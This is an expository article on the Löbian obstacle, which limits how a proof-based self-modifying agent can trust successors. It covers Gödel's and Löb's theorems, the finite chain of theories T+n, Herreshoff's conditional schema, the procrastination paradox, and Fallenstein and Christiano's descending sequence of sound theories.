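# Loss of consistency strength across a finite chain of self-modifying agents

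## Why an agent that relies on proof can trust only a weaker successor

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory rich enough to describe proofs, including its own, can prove itself consistent. This matters for a hypothetical agent that can rewrite itself but acts only on what it can prove. Before such an agent switches on a new version, it has to prove that the new version will behave well, which depends on whether the new version's proofs are reliable. If both versions reason from the same axioms, the agent has to prove that its own axioms are reliable, which is roughly what Gödel ruled out. It can prove this for weaker axioms, so it can build a weaker successor, which can build a still weaker one, until the series stops.

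Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They say an agent "tiles" when it approves a successor of nearly the same design, which can approve another in turn, like a pattern repeating across a floor. Yudkowsky announced the paper in June 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, as an early, unreviewed draft and asked readers to report mathematical errors.

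The announcement also explains the interest in proof. If each rewrite carries an independent chance of catastrophe, a long enough series of rewrites will probably run into one. Statistical testing always leaves some such chance, while a proof from true axioms leaves none. Yudkowsky did not offer the model as a realistic design. He compared the problem to chess, where someone who cannot say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and will not get far with a limited machine. One reader objected that so many models of a self-improving machine are possible that work on any single one will probably turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a formal model with known faults at least lets people state precisely what it cannot do.

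### The agent and its criterion of action

The agent in the draft has a goal, G, and a list of possible acts. It performs an act only after proving, in some fixed theory, that the act leads either to G or to a default outcome in which nothing important happens. If it finds no proof, it does nothing. Building another agent is one of the possible acts, so it requires the same kind of proof.

Call the parent A1 and its theory T, and call the proposed successor A0 and its theory T′. Write Safe(b) for the sentence "if A0 performs act b, then G comes about or nothing of importance happens". A1 has A0's design in front of it. It can read the code and confirm that A0's motors move only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. This gives A1 its first premise:

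(1) For every act b: if A0 performs b, then T′ proves Safe(b).

A1 can also confirm that an A0 which never acts leaves the world in the default state. To justify building A0, what it still needs is

(2) For every act b: if A0 performs b, then Safe(b).

Line (1) concerns what A0 has proved, and line (2) concerns what will happen in the world. To get from one to the other, A1 needs a bridge:

(3) For every act b: if T′ proves Safe(b), then Safe(b).

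An outside observer who believes the axioms of T′ takes (3) for granted, but A1 has to prove it in T. This step fails when T and T′ are the same theory.

The same gap appears in a model with probabilities and utilities. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave their agent a trusted fallback policy, such as "do nothing", and a clever but untrusted component that suggests improvements. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof, in T, that the suggested act has at least the expected utility of the fallback. Otherwise it uses the fallback. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. People who believe that the theorems of T are true can conclude that the design never does worse than its fallback. An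 agent can draw the same conclusion about its successor only if it can prove that the theorems of T are true.

### Soundness, consistency and strength

A theory, for this purpose, is a set of axioms whose theorems a program can list. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, is one. The set theory ZF, which with the axiom of choice becomes ZFC and suffices for all ordinary mathematics, is another and much stronger one. A program can check whether a string of symbols is a proof, and numbers can code strings of symbols, so the claim that a proof exists is itself a claim of arithmetic. The notation □_T φ stands for the arithmetical sentence that a proof of φ from the axioms of T exists. The soundness schema for T is then the collection of sentences

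□_T φ(x) → φ(x)

with one sentence for each formula φ, and x ranging over the natural numbers. Line (3) consists of instances of the schema for T′. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, T cannot replace this infinite list with the single statement "everything T proves is true", because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no formula in a theory's own language picks out exactly the true sentences of that language.

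Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and it is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. It is consistent because PA cannot refute the new axiom, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it is unsound because the axiom is false. An agent reasoning in this theory would never contradict itself, but it would prove that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one, and it might make plans on that basis. A parent therefore needs to know more than that its successor's theory is consistent before it can trust what the successor proves.

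The soundness schema for a theory T implies that T is consistent. Substituting 0 = 1 for φ gives the instance "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is refutable, this is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", the usual statement that T is consistent, written Con(T). Any theory that proves the soundness schema for T′ therefore proves Con(T′). Logicians rank theories by consistency strength, placing a theory above any other that it proves consistent, so a parent that can justify (3) in full generality ranks above its successor.

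An agent can prove that its successor's theory is sound if its own theory is sufficiently stronger. Let A1 reason in ZF and A0 in PA. In ZF the natural numbers form a set, so A1 can define what it means for an arithmetical sentence to be true of that set. It proves that the axioms of PA are true in this sense and that the rules of inference preserve truth. By induction on the length of proofs, it concludes that every theorem of PA is true. Every instance of the soundness schema for PA follows, including line (3), so A1 can build A0. The argument does not carry over to a successor that reasons in ZF, because ZF cannot define truth for the whole language of set theory. Two theorems rule out the other ways of justifying such a successor.

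### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough elementary arithmetic, T does not prove Con(T). Such a T therefore cannot prove its full soundness schema, because the instance for 0 = 1 implies Con(T). But A1 needs only the instances about the safety of A0's acts, and 0 = 1 is not among them, so this argument does not rule out that T could prove the instances A1 needs.

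Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 ends that hope. Writing T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", it states:

T ⊢ □_T φ → φ if and only if T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a theory proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" only for those φ that it already proves. Löb was working on a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences equivalent to their own provability. Henkin was also the anonymous referee whom Löb credited with the general theorem.

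The Open Logic Project's textbook introduces the proof with an argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then Santa Claus exists, because X states that he does if X is true. This shows that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. So X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

Löb's proof runs the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives it from three facts about provability in PA, which hold equally for stronger theories of the usual kind (□ is short for □_T):

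- (a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- (b) T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (c) T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies the counterpart of X, a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → φ), from the definition of L by (a) and (b)
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), from 1 by (b)
3. □L → □□L, by (c)
4. □L → □φ, from 2 and 3
5. □L → φ, from 4 and the assumption
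6. L, because line 5 is the right-hand side of its definition
7. □L, from 6 by (a)
8. φ, from 5 and 7

The assumption enters only once, at line 5. Up to that point T has shown that if L is provable then φ is provable, which is harmless. With truth there is no gap to cross, since a sentence and the claim that it is true stand or fall together. With provability there is one, and it is what keeps ordinary theories from proving everything by the Santa Claus argument. An instance of the soundness schema closes the gap for φ. (Put 0 = 1 for φ, and Gödel's second theorem drops out as a special case.)

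### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose A1 and A0 both reason in T. For a particular act b, line (3) becomes □_T Safe(b) → Safe(b), and by Löb's theorem T proves this only if it proves Safe(b). So A1 can rely on A0's future proof about b only if A1 has already proved either that b turns out well or that A0 will never perform it. A1 must have done this for every act on A0's list, and then the fact that A0 demands proofs gives A1 no further reason to build it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

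In the version with utilities, Fallenstein and Soares observed that a parent sharing its successor's theory would have to prove that every act open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The fallback would then have to be provably the worst possible policy, which no sensible designer wants.

Adding the missing schema as an axiom does not help. The diagonal lemma can be used to write down a theory that extends ZFC and includes its own soundness schema among its axioms, but by Gödel's theorem such a theory is inconsistent. It proves every sentence, so an agent using it could find a proof in favour of any act. An agent that stays with plain ZFC avoids this, but it cannot use the argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite, such as one that leaves its reasoning unchanged.

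Moving to a stronger successor makes matters no better. If the axioms of T′ include those of T, then T can prove that whatever T proves, T′ proves too. A parent in T that had the soundness schema for T′ could therefore derive the schema for T, and would be inconsistent. Nor can two different theories vouch for each other. Suppose T proves Con(T′) and T′ proves Con(T), and reason inside T. If T were inconsistent, some finite proof of a contradiction would exist, and T′ could verify it and so prove T inconsistent. But T′ also proves T consistent, so T′ would be inconsistent, contrary to Con(T′). Hence T proves Con(T), and Gödel's theorem applies. As long as the parent insists on the full schema, its successor must stand strictly lower in consistency strength. (Later constructions get round this by weakening what the parent has to prove, or by attaching conditions to it.)

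The Löbian obstacle blocks ordinary rewrites, in which a successor keeps its parent's reasoning and changes some small thing elsewhere. It is easily confused with the better-known fact that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it is safe. That fact is less troublesome, because an agent could still function if it rejected every rewrite whose safety it could not prove, though it would lose some good ones.

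### Why the parent cannot check the proofs beforehand

If A0 gives A1 a particular proof of Safe(b), A1 can accept it without trusting T in general. A1 checks the proof line by line, and since the axioms are its own, it has then proved Safe(b) for itself, without any loss of strength. T even proves, for each particular number n, that if n codes a proof of φ, then φ. Whether n codes such a proof can be calculated. If it does, T proves φ. Otherwise, T proves that n does not code a proof of φ, and the conditional holds trivially. But T cannot combine these infinitely many cases into the single sentence "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ" unless it already proves φ.

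When A1 decides whether to build A0, however, it has no proofs to check. A0 will find them later, in situations that A1 may never have considered. To check them all in advance, A1 would have to go through every situation A0 might meet and find every proof A0 might find. It would then have done all of A0's thinking and could get the same results from a lookup table. Programmers who write a strong chess program are in a similar position. They cannot predict its moves unless they play as well as it does, but they have good general reasons to expect it to win.

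Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required any acceptable solution to let a parent approve a successor without knowing which particular acts the successor will perform. They called this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In the formal model, A0's acts may appear in A1's reasoning only under a quantifier, as in "for every act b" in lines (1) to (3). A1 has to accept proofs it has not seen, based on a general statement about all of them, and Löb's theorem prevents A1 from proving that statement for its own theory.

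T+1, which is T plus the soundness schema for T, is the smallest extension of T that proves the statement for T. An agent A1 that reasons in T+1 can build an agent A0 that reasons in T. A0 must then make the same decision about its own successor with one fewer schema.

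## How the chain runs out and what is lost

T+0 is T itself, and T+(n+1) is T+n together with the soundness schema for T+n. An agent that reasons in T+2 can build one that reasons in T+1, which can build one that reasons in T. An agent that reasons in T+n therefore has n rewrites left, at least by this method.

Fallenstein and Soares gave an example with ZFC as the bottom theory and a parent at level seven. The axioms of ZFC+7 include the soundness schema for ZFC+6, so the parent can approve a successor that checks its proofs in ZFC+6. That successor can build an agent that uses ZFC+5 in the same way. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in plain ZFC. It has no soundness schema for ZFC, so it cannot justify another rewrite of this kind. The upper levels are hardly more doubtful than ZFC, since all of them are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which mathematicians usually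 assume when they want to prove ZFC consistent.

The loss of strength does not depend on how much the rewrite changes. If the agent in ZFC+7 corrects a spelling mistake in one of its error messages, the corrected version will still act on proofs that it finds later, so it has to check them in ZFC+6 or something weaker.

An agent cannot avoid the loss by leaving its code unchanged. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an action settles both what the agent does to the outside world and the state in which it leaves itself, so keeping the present code needs the same justification as changing it. But an unchanged agent would still reason in ZFC+7, which does not prove its own soundness schema. If the agent made one decision a second and had to justify its next version each time, it would run out of levels in seven seconds, even if it had nothing to improve. After that, it could still perform any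 act that it could directly prove to be good, and it could still build a successor that reasons in PA, though that successor would lack nearly all of set theory.

### Starting higher

The designer can allow more rewrites by starting with a larger number, but has to choose that number in advance. A short program can list the axioms of T+1,000,000,000, and anyone who believes that T is sound should believe the same of T+1, then of T+2, and so on. An agent that starts at that level has a billion rewrites, which is a fair answer if the only worry is that seven is too few.

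An agent can put off choosing a finite level by starting at level ω, but only until its first rewrite. The ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity, so after all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Let T+ω contain the axioms of every T+n. For each finite n, T+ω proves the soundness schema for T+n, because that schema is among the axioms of T+(n+1). An agent in T+ω can therefore build a successor at any finite level. It cannot build one at level ω, by Löb's theorem, and every level below ω is finite. Its first rewrite must therefore take it down to some finite level n, and after that it has n rewrites left.

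An agent using T+ω cannot put off the choice by building a successor whose level can be set later to any finite n. To approve this design, the agent would need a single proof that T+n is sound for every n. Any proof in T+ω uses only finitely many axioms, all of which belong to some T+n, so proving every T+n sound amounts to proving T+ω sound, which an agent using T+ω cannot do.

An agent at level ω+1 can build one at level ω, so it can delay the choice by one rewrite. For any ordinal α, T+α consists of T and the soundness schemas for every T+β with β smaller than α. The ordinal must be computable, meaning that a program can decide which of any two elements comes first in some ordering of length α, because otherwise no program could list the axioms.

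However large α is, the chain of rewrites stops. Each rewrite moves the agent to a smaller ordinal, and the ordinals are well-ordered, which means that every non-empty collection of them has a smallest member. Suppose a chain went on for ever, and consider the smallest ordinal it passes through. The agent at that level builds a successor at a smaller one, which the chain also passes through, and this is a contradiction. If α is infinite, nobody can say beforehand how many rewrites there will be, but the number is finite. (The argument depends on levels arranged in this way. Herreshoff's sequence T–n has a different arrangement and never reaches a bottom.)

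Alan Turing introduced such hierarchies in 1939, long before anyone applied them to self-modifying agents. He built them from consistency statements and some stronger principles, and found that a theory's strength depends on more than the size of its ordinal. As *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) explains, the theory at a given level also depends on how one describes the ordinal to a computer, and two descriptions of the same ordinal can give different theories. Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence (one of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any given number), some description of ω+1 yields a theory that proves the sentence.

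The proof uses a program that lists T and the theories above it, each of which adds the statement that the one before is consistent. Before adding each theory, the program checks whether the next number has property P. If it finds a number without P, it adds a theory U, which consists of everything on the list together with the statement that the list is consistent. The rest of the argument takes place in U. If some number lacked P, the list would contain U and would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. But the list's consistency is an axiom of U, so U proves that every number has P.

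When the sentence is true, the program never adds U to the list, and U is at level ω+1 as intended. But we can know that U is at that level only if we already know that the sentence is true, and Turing called the theorem "of no value".

Solomon Feferman obtained a much stronger result in 1962. Turing had also iterated local reflection, a soundness schema without the variable x. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) describes how Feferman replaced it with the schema that has the variable, which is the one used here. With suitable descriptions of the ordinals, every true sentence of arithmetic then becomes provable at some level. This does not help the agent either, since it would need a way to tell which descriptions to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* notes that if the axioms of T are true, so is every theory in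 the hierarchy whose label really describes an ordinal. The proof takes place in a stronger theory outside the hierarchy.

### The mathematics that disappears

An agent that gives up a soundness schema also gives up theorems about ordinary numbers. The best-known example concerns the sequences that Reuben Goodstein described in 1944. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in powers of 3, then every 3 is replaced with a 4 and 1 is subtracted again, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it grows for so long that the number of terms before it reaches 0 has more than 120 million digits.

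Yet every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. To see why, replace the base in each term with ω:

| Term | Written in its base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. So the ordinals in the last column fall while the numbers in the first column rise, and the sequence must end for the same reason that a chain of rewrites must. All these ordinals are below ε0, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

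According to *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014), Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent inspired Goodstein, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. PA does prove, for each starting number separately, that the sequence ends. Gentzen had shown that PA proves induction up to each particular ordinal below ε0, and the proof for a given starting number needs only one such ordinal, while the general theorem needs all of them at once. This is why logicians assign ε0 to PA as its proof-theoretic ordinal, which measures the length of the well-orderings that a theory can prove to be well-ordered.

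PA+1 proves the general theorem that every Goodstein sequence ends. PA's proofs for individual starting numbers follow one pattern, and *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) describes how a simple program can write out proofs of this kind. PA can verify that such a program works, so it proves the sentence "for every number m, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from m ends". PA+1 can then use the soundness schema for PA to drop the words "PA proves" and obtain the theorem.

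*A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) uses a similar argument to prove induction up to ε0 itself, for Π1 properties. Suppose an ordinal has the property whenever all smaller ordinals have it, but some α below ε0 lacks it. A computer can confirm that α lacks the property, so PA proves this. PA also proves induction up to α, and therefore proves that some ordinal lacks the property even though all smaller ordinals have it. By the soundness schema, this theorem of PA is true, which contradicts the supposition.

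Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, calculated how much strength a soundness schema adds to ACA0, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers with the same arithmetical theorems as PA. Adding α layers of soundness for statements about all sets of numbers produces a theory with ordinal ε_α. One layer therefore raises the ordinal from ε0 to ε1, the next ordinal after ε0 that satisfies ω^ε = ε. PA+1 has the same ordinal. Pakhomov and Walsh credit Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev with earlier calculations of this kind for theories of numbers alone. Adding only the sentence Con(PA) to PA yields a much weaker theory, to which *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) assigns the ordinal ε0×2, on a scale that counts iterated consistency statements and also assigns ε0 to PA. An agent that moves from PA+1 to PA thus loses much more than the knowledge that PA is consistent.

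These examples come from the bottom of the hierarchy. An agent that starts in ZFC+7 never loses Goodstein's theorem, because ZFC proves it. It does lose arithmetical statements that only a theory stronger than ZFC can prove, but few mathematicians would need them. Losing the ability to approve successors is more serious for an agent that begins with strong axioms.

### Why a finite chain is unsatisfactory

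Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had three complaints about this chain. First, the agent gets a limited number of rewrites, and the limit is unrelated to their quality. Second, its mathematical strength falls with each rewrite, although the purpose of rewriting is improvement. A faster successor with weaker axioms might find more proofs in an hour, but some theorems would be out of its reach however long it searched. Third, when the agent reads its own source code, it finds a design that it would refuse to build, because it acts on proofs in T+7 but cannot approve another agent that does the same.

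To support the third complaint, they quoted a remark the mathematician Nik Weaver had made on a different subject. Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* attacked the standard view of how far one school in the foundations of mathematics can go by its own principles. Suppose we could show that a rational person would accept every statement in some set S. That person should be able to see this too, and could then go beyond S, for instance by asserting that S is consistent. So S cannot have been everything the person would accept.

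Weaver considered several ways around the objection. One is that the person sees that every statement in S has a proof they would accept, but still cannot accept all the statements. Weaver found it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs with this effect. An agent restricted to PA is in this position with Goodstein sequences. It can prove that PA proves every case, but it cannot conclude that every sequence ends. A person who trusted PA would draw that conclusion and thereby move up to PA+1, but the agent's design permits it to act only on what PA proves.

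Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, would like an agent to be able to reason that its successor reasons much as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. A satisfactory repair would permit this inference in some form, place no limit on the number of successors, and let each one keep its parent's full strength. Fallenstein and Soares added that a repair must not make the agent trust its later versions so much that it leaves a task to them forever.

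Fallenstein and Soares argue that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty when translated into their model. There, the machine's fallback is to turn into an identical Gödel machine, and it must prove that a rewrite is better than this. It cannot prove that a successor using the same theory reasons soundly, so it could accept only successors with weaker theories, which again makes the chain finite.

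A second problem arises when the machine compares a rewrite with carrying on without it. The machine cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If it is, a future version that the machine reaches by carrying on might use the theory to approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

### Whether the limit matters in practice

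In late 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in program verification, doubted that any of this would be a problem for a real system. He was commenting on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into the obstacle from Löb's theorem, and that programmers routinely prove useful facts about programs. A self-modifying system could restrict itself to new versions that are easy to check. For example, it might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and work out which groups could lead to which others. Checking a proposed decision rule would then be a finite calculation.

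Benja Fallenstein replied that these methods examine the details of a particular program, whereas a long series of rewrites needs a different kind of argument. The first version has to be confident about the millionth, whose design may rest on principles that nobody yet understands. The first version can reason only that each version will build safe successors because its predecessor built it to do so, and the Löbian obstacle blocks this kind of reasoning.

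Fallenstein illustrated the disagreement by imagining a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up with different values or stop functioning, unless it noticed how much confidence each change required and gave up most of the changes. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach that confidence except formally verified proofs, but said that a convincing case that ordinary reasoning could reach it would count against the importance of the obstacle.

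Steinhardt answered that the real objection was the lack of concrete examples. He said that experience with program analysis suggested the opposite, and that the institute had not produced a realistic system that ran into the problem. Fallenstein offered only simplified models, saying that nobody could yet write down a self-improving general intelligence of any kind. The reply about billions of changes is a good argument for proof but a weaker one against a finite chain, since a designer can start at level one trillion as easily as at level seven. Paul Christiano, another participant, defended the research on different grounds, arguing that whatever happens in practice, no known formal framework captures the thought that one's decisions are good because one's beliefs match reality.

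The dispute is also about whether the agent must rely on proof at all. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. Soares and Fallenstein were less hopeful about changing the framework, because many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early attempts to assign probabilities to logical sentences.

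## Endless sequences of theories and their limits

The sequence of theories T+n descends to a lowest theory. An obvious repair is to number the theories upwards, so that the first agent reasons in W_0, its successor in W_1, and so on without end. Let W_n consist of PA and the soundness schema for W_(n+1). Each agent could then justify building the next one, and there would be no last agent.

The definition is circular, because W_0 mentions W_1, which mentions W_2, but the diagonal lemma produces theories that fit it. Unfortunately, all of them are inconsistent. Let P be the sentence "at least one of the theories W_n is consistent", and reason in PA with P as an extra axiom:

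1. Some W_n is consistent.
2. W_n proves that W_(n+1) is consistent, so W_n proves P.
3. W_n also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA and P together prove.
4. Since W_n is consistent, PA and P together are consistent.

PA with P thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes P. Since PA is sound, no W_n is consistent.

Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein worked out an even shorter proof at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in December 2013, and Stiennon wrote it up in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. They showed that a circular definition of this kind has only one solution, up to equivalence. The sequence in which every theory is a bare contradiction is a solution, because a theory with the soundness schema for a contradictory theory can prove anything. Any other solution must therefore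 be equivalent to this one.

Step 2 in the longer argument requires PA to prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. PA can prove this about W_n from the definition. The argument would fail if each theory did prove the next one consistent but PA could not prove that they all do.

### Herreshoff's conditional schema

Marcello Herreshoff's sequence T–n, which appears in the 2013 draft on tiling agents, takes advantage of this. T–n consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

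if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then (□_T–(n+1) φ(x) → φ(x)).

A computer can check whether a particular number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, no number does, and PA can prove this for each number separately. T–n therefore proves the full soundness schema for T–(n+1). But PA cannot prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent.

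To show that T–0 is consistent, suppose inside ZF that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The condition in T–n is then false, so its extra axioms add nothing and T–n is equivalent to PA. T–(n−1) has the soundness schema for T–n, so it is equivalent to PA+1. T–(n−2) is equivalent to PA+2, and so on up to T–0, which is equivalent to PA+n. ZF proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T–0 is consistent. Equivalently, ZF proves that if T–0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.

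We can show, arguing outside ZF, that if ZF is consistent, T–0 is too. If T–0 were inconsistent, ZF could prove this and therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. The consistency of the remaining theories follows one by one, because if a consistent theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, the next one is in fact consistent.

An agent that starts in T–0 can keep building successors forever while retaining a good deal of mathematics. T–(n+1) contains PA, so T–n has the soundness schema for PA and therefore contains PA+1. Since this holds for every n, T–(n+1) also contains PA+1, so T–n contains PA+2, and so on. Consistency strength still falls with each successor, but every theory contains PA+k for every finite k, so every agent in the sequence can prove Goodstein's theorem.

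The drawback is that T–0 proves a false statement, that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, suppose we add Con(ZF) as an axiom to every T–n. The new axiom implies that every number passes the check, so all the conditions hold. One instance of the schema in T–n is "if T–(n+1) proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent". Together with Con(ZF), this instance implies that T–(n+1) does not refute Con(ZF), and hence that the next enlarged theory is consistent. This reasoning can be carried out in PA for every n at once, so the argument against W_n shows that all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. Every T–n therefore refutes Con(ZF).

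T–0 also proves that the line of successors will end, because an agent whose number codes a contradiction in ZF would have only PA to reason with. If ZF is consistent, no such agent exists, so the line is endless even though each agent in it can prove that it is finite.

### The procrastination paradox

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if a program can list an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the full soundness schema for the next, then the theories are unsound.

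A story about a button explains the theorem. A line of agents, one for each theory T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, wants someone to press a button, and it does not matter when. Agent n leaves the button alone if T_n proves that some later agent will press it. Otherwise, agent n presses it. (These are idealised agents, with unlimited time to look for proofs.)

T_n proves that if agent n does nothing, a later agent will press the button. In the proof, agent n+1 either presses it or does not. If it does not, T_(n+1) proves that some later agent will, and by the soundness schema for T_(n+1) this is true. Agent n was looking for this proof, so it leaves the button alone. All the other agents do the same for the same reason, and nobody ever presses it. Every theory in the sequence has proved that somebody will, so every one of them is unsound.

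Fallenstein and Soares describe a single agent that keeps its theory and trusts its own later reasoning. They call its problem the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do some work later. They also point out an advantage of the Löbian obstacle. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC cannot trust its successor's proofs, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. The paradox also arises outside formal proof, in almost the same form, in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities to get around the obstacle.

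### A sequence of sound theories

Since full soundness schemas are out of the question for sound theories, Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, asked for less. The note describes joint work with Christiano from the same workshop. Its theories, here called C_n, each add one axiom to PA:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then C_(n+1) is consistent.

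As before, C_n can check its own number and then prove that C_(n+1) is consistent. The earlier proof that the theories are consistent also still applies. If ZFC were inconsistent, some C_n would be equivalent to PA, the one before it to PA with Con(PA), and so on back to C_0, and ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent.

This time the theories are also sound. The only axiom of C_n outside PA is that C_(n+1) is consistent if a condition holds. This axiom is true because C_(n+1) is consistent. The argument by which T–n refutes Con(ZF) does not apply here, because it uses an instance of the soundness schema for the sentence "ZF is inconsistent", and C_n has no such instance.

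The sequence does not depend on ZFC because, as Fallenstein noted, the condition can refer to contradictions in C_0 itself. One then only needs to believe that PA, PA with Con(PA), and the further theories obtained by repeating this step are each consistent.

If an agent's goal is a Π1 sentence, it can trust its successor's proofs about that goal as long as it can prove that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the goal is "the world is never destroyed", and a computer could in principle check whether the world still exists at any given time. Suppose also that C_(n+1) proves that some act keeps the world safe forever. If this were false, the world would end at some definite time, and a long enough calculation would show it. C_(n+1) would then also prove that the act destroys the world, which would make C_(n+1) inconsistent, but C_n proves that it is consistent. An agent using C_n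 can therefore rely on any such proof its successor finds. The argument does not work for "someone will eventually press the button". If nobody ever does, no finite calculation will show it, so an agent using C_n cannot use its successor's proofs as a reason to wait.

Fallenstein and Soares extended this to an agent that compares expected utilities. Each future moment has a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor that shrinks over time so that the total is finite. The agent must prove that an act is at least as good as its fallback, which means comparing two infinite sums. They rewrote this comparison as a claim about all pairs of times T and T′: the act's discounted utilities up to T, plus the discounted total for later moments if each had the maximum utility of 1, must be at least the fallback's total up to T′. If the discounts, their sum and the utilities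 are computable rational numbers, each pair can be checked with a finite calculation, so the whole claim is a Π1 sentence. Fallenstein and Soares said that agents using sound theories of this kind could justify rewrites indefinitely, but they left out the details of the proof.

The agents still lose consistency strength at each step, because C_n proves that C_(n+1) is consistent, but C_(n+1) does not prove its own consistency. Their proof-theoretic ordinal, however, eventually stops falling. The extra axiom of C_(n+1) is a Π1 sentence, so C_n proves it too, and C_n therefore contains C_(n+1). This means the ordinal never rises along the sequence, and since no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, it is constant from some point on. An agent that starts there can have any number of successors without the ordinal falling. Fallenstein conjectured that every C_n has the same ordinal as PA, but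 had not had time to check.

Since C_0 contains all the later theories, the first agent has no reason to use any of them itself. But it can justify a successor that uses C_1, and not one that uses C_0.

### The boundary between Π2 and Π3

Logicians studied such endless sequences long before anyone connected them with agents. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) collects the main results and adds new ones. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that it could, even if all the theories are sound. They also found that, for any such sequence, PA cannot prove that each theory proves the next one consistent. W_n violates this restriction. Smoryński's 1985 book on self-reference records these results,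 so a sequence with the main property of C_n was in print at least 28 years before the workshop.

T–n also had a forerunner in Visser's *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988), which constructed an endless sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the full soundness schema for the next. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, the condition again concerns contradictions in ZF, and the consistency proof is much like the one for T–n. Visser contrasted such sequences with the ascending hierarchies of Turing and Feferman, which start from an accepted theory and extend it by reflecting on it. A descending sequence has no such starting point. In each theory, we claim to know that the next is sound, and Visser called the theories "thoroughly ungrounded".

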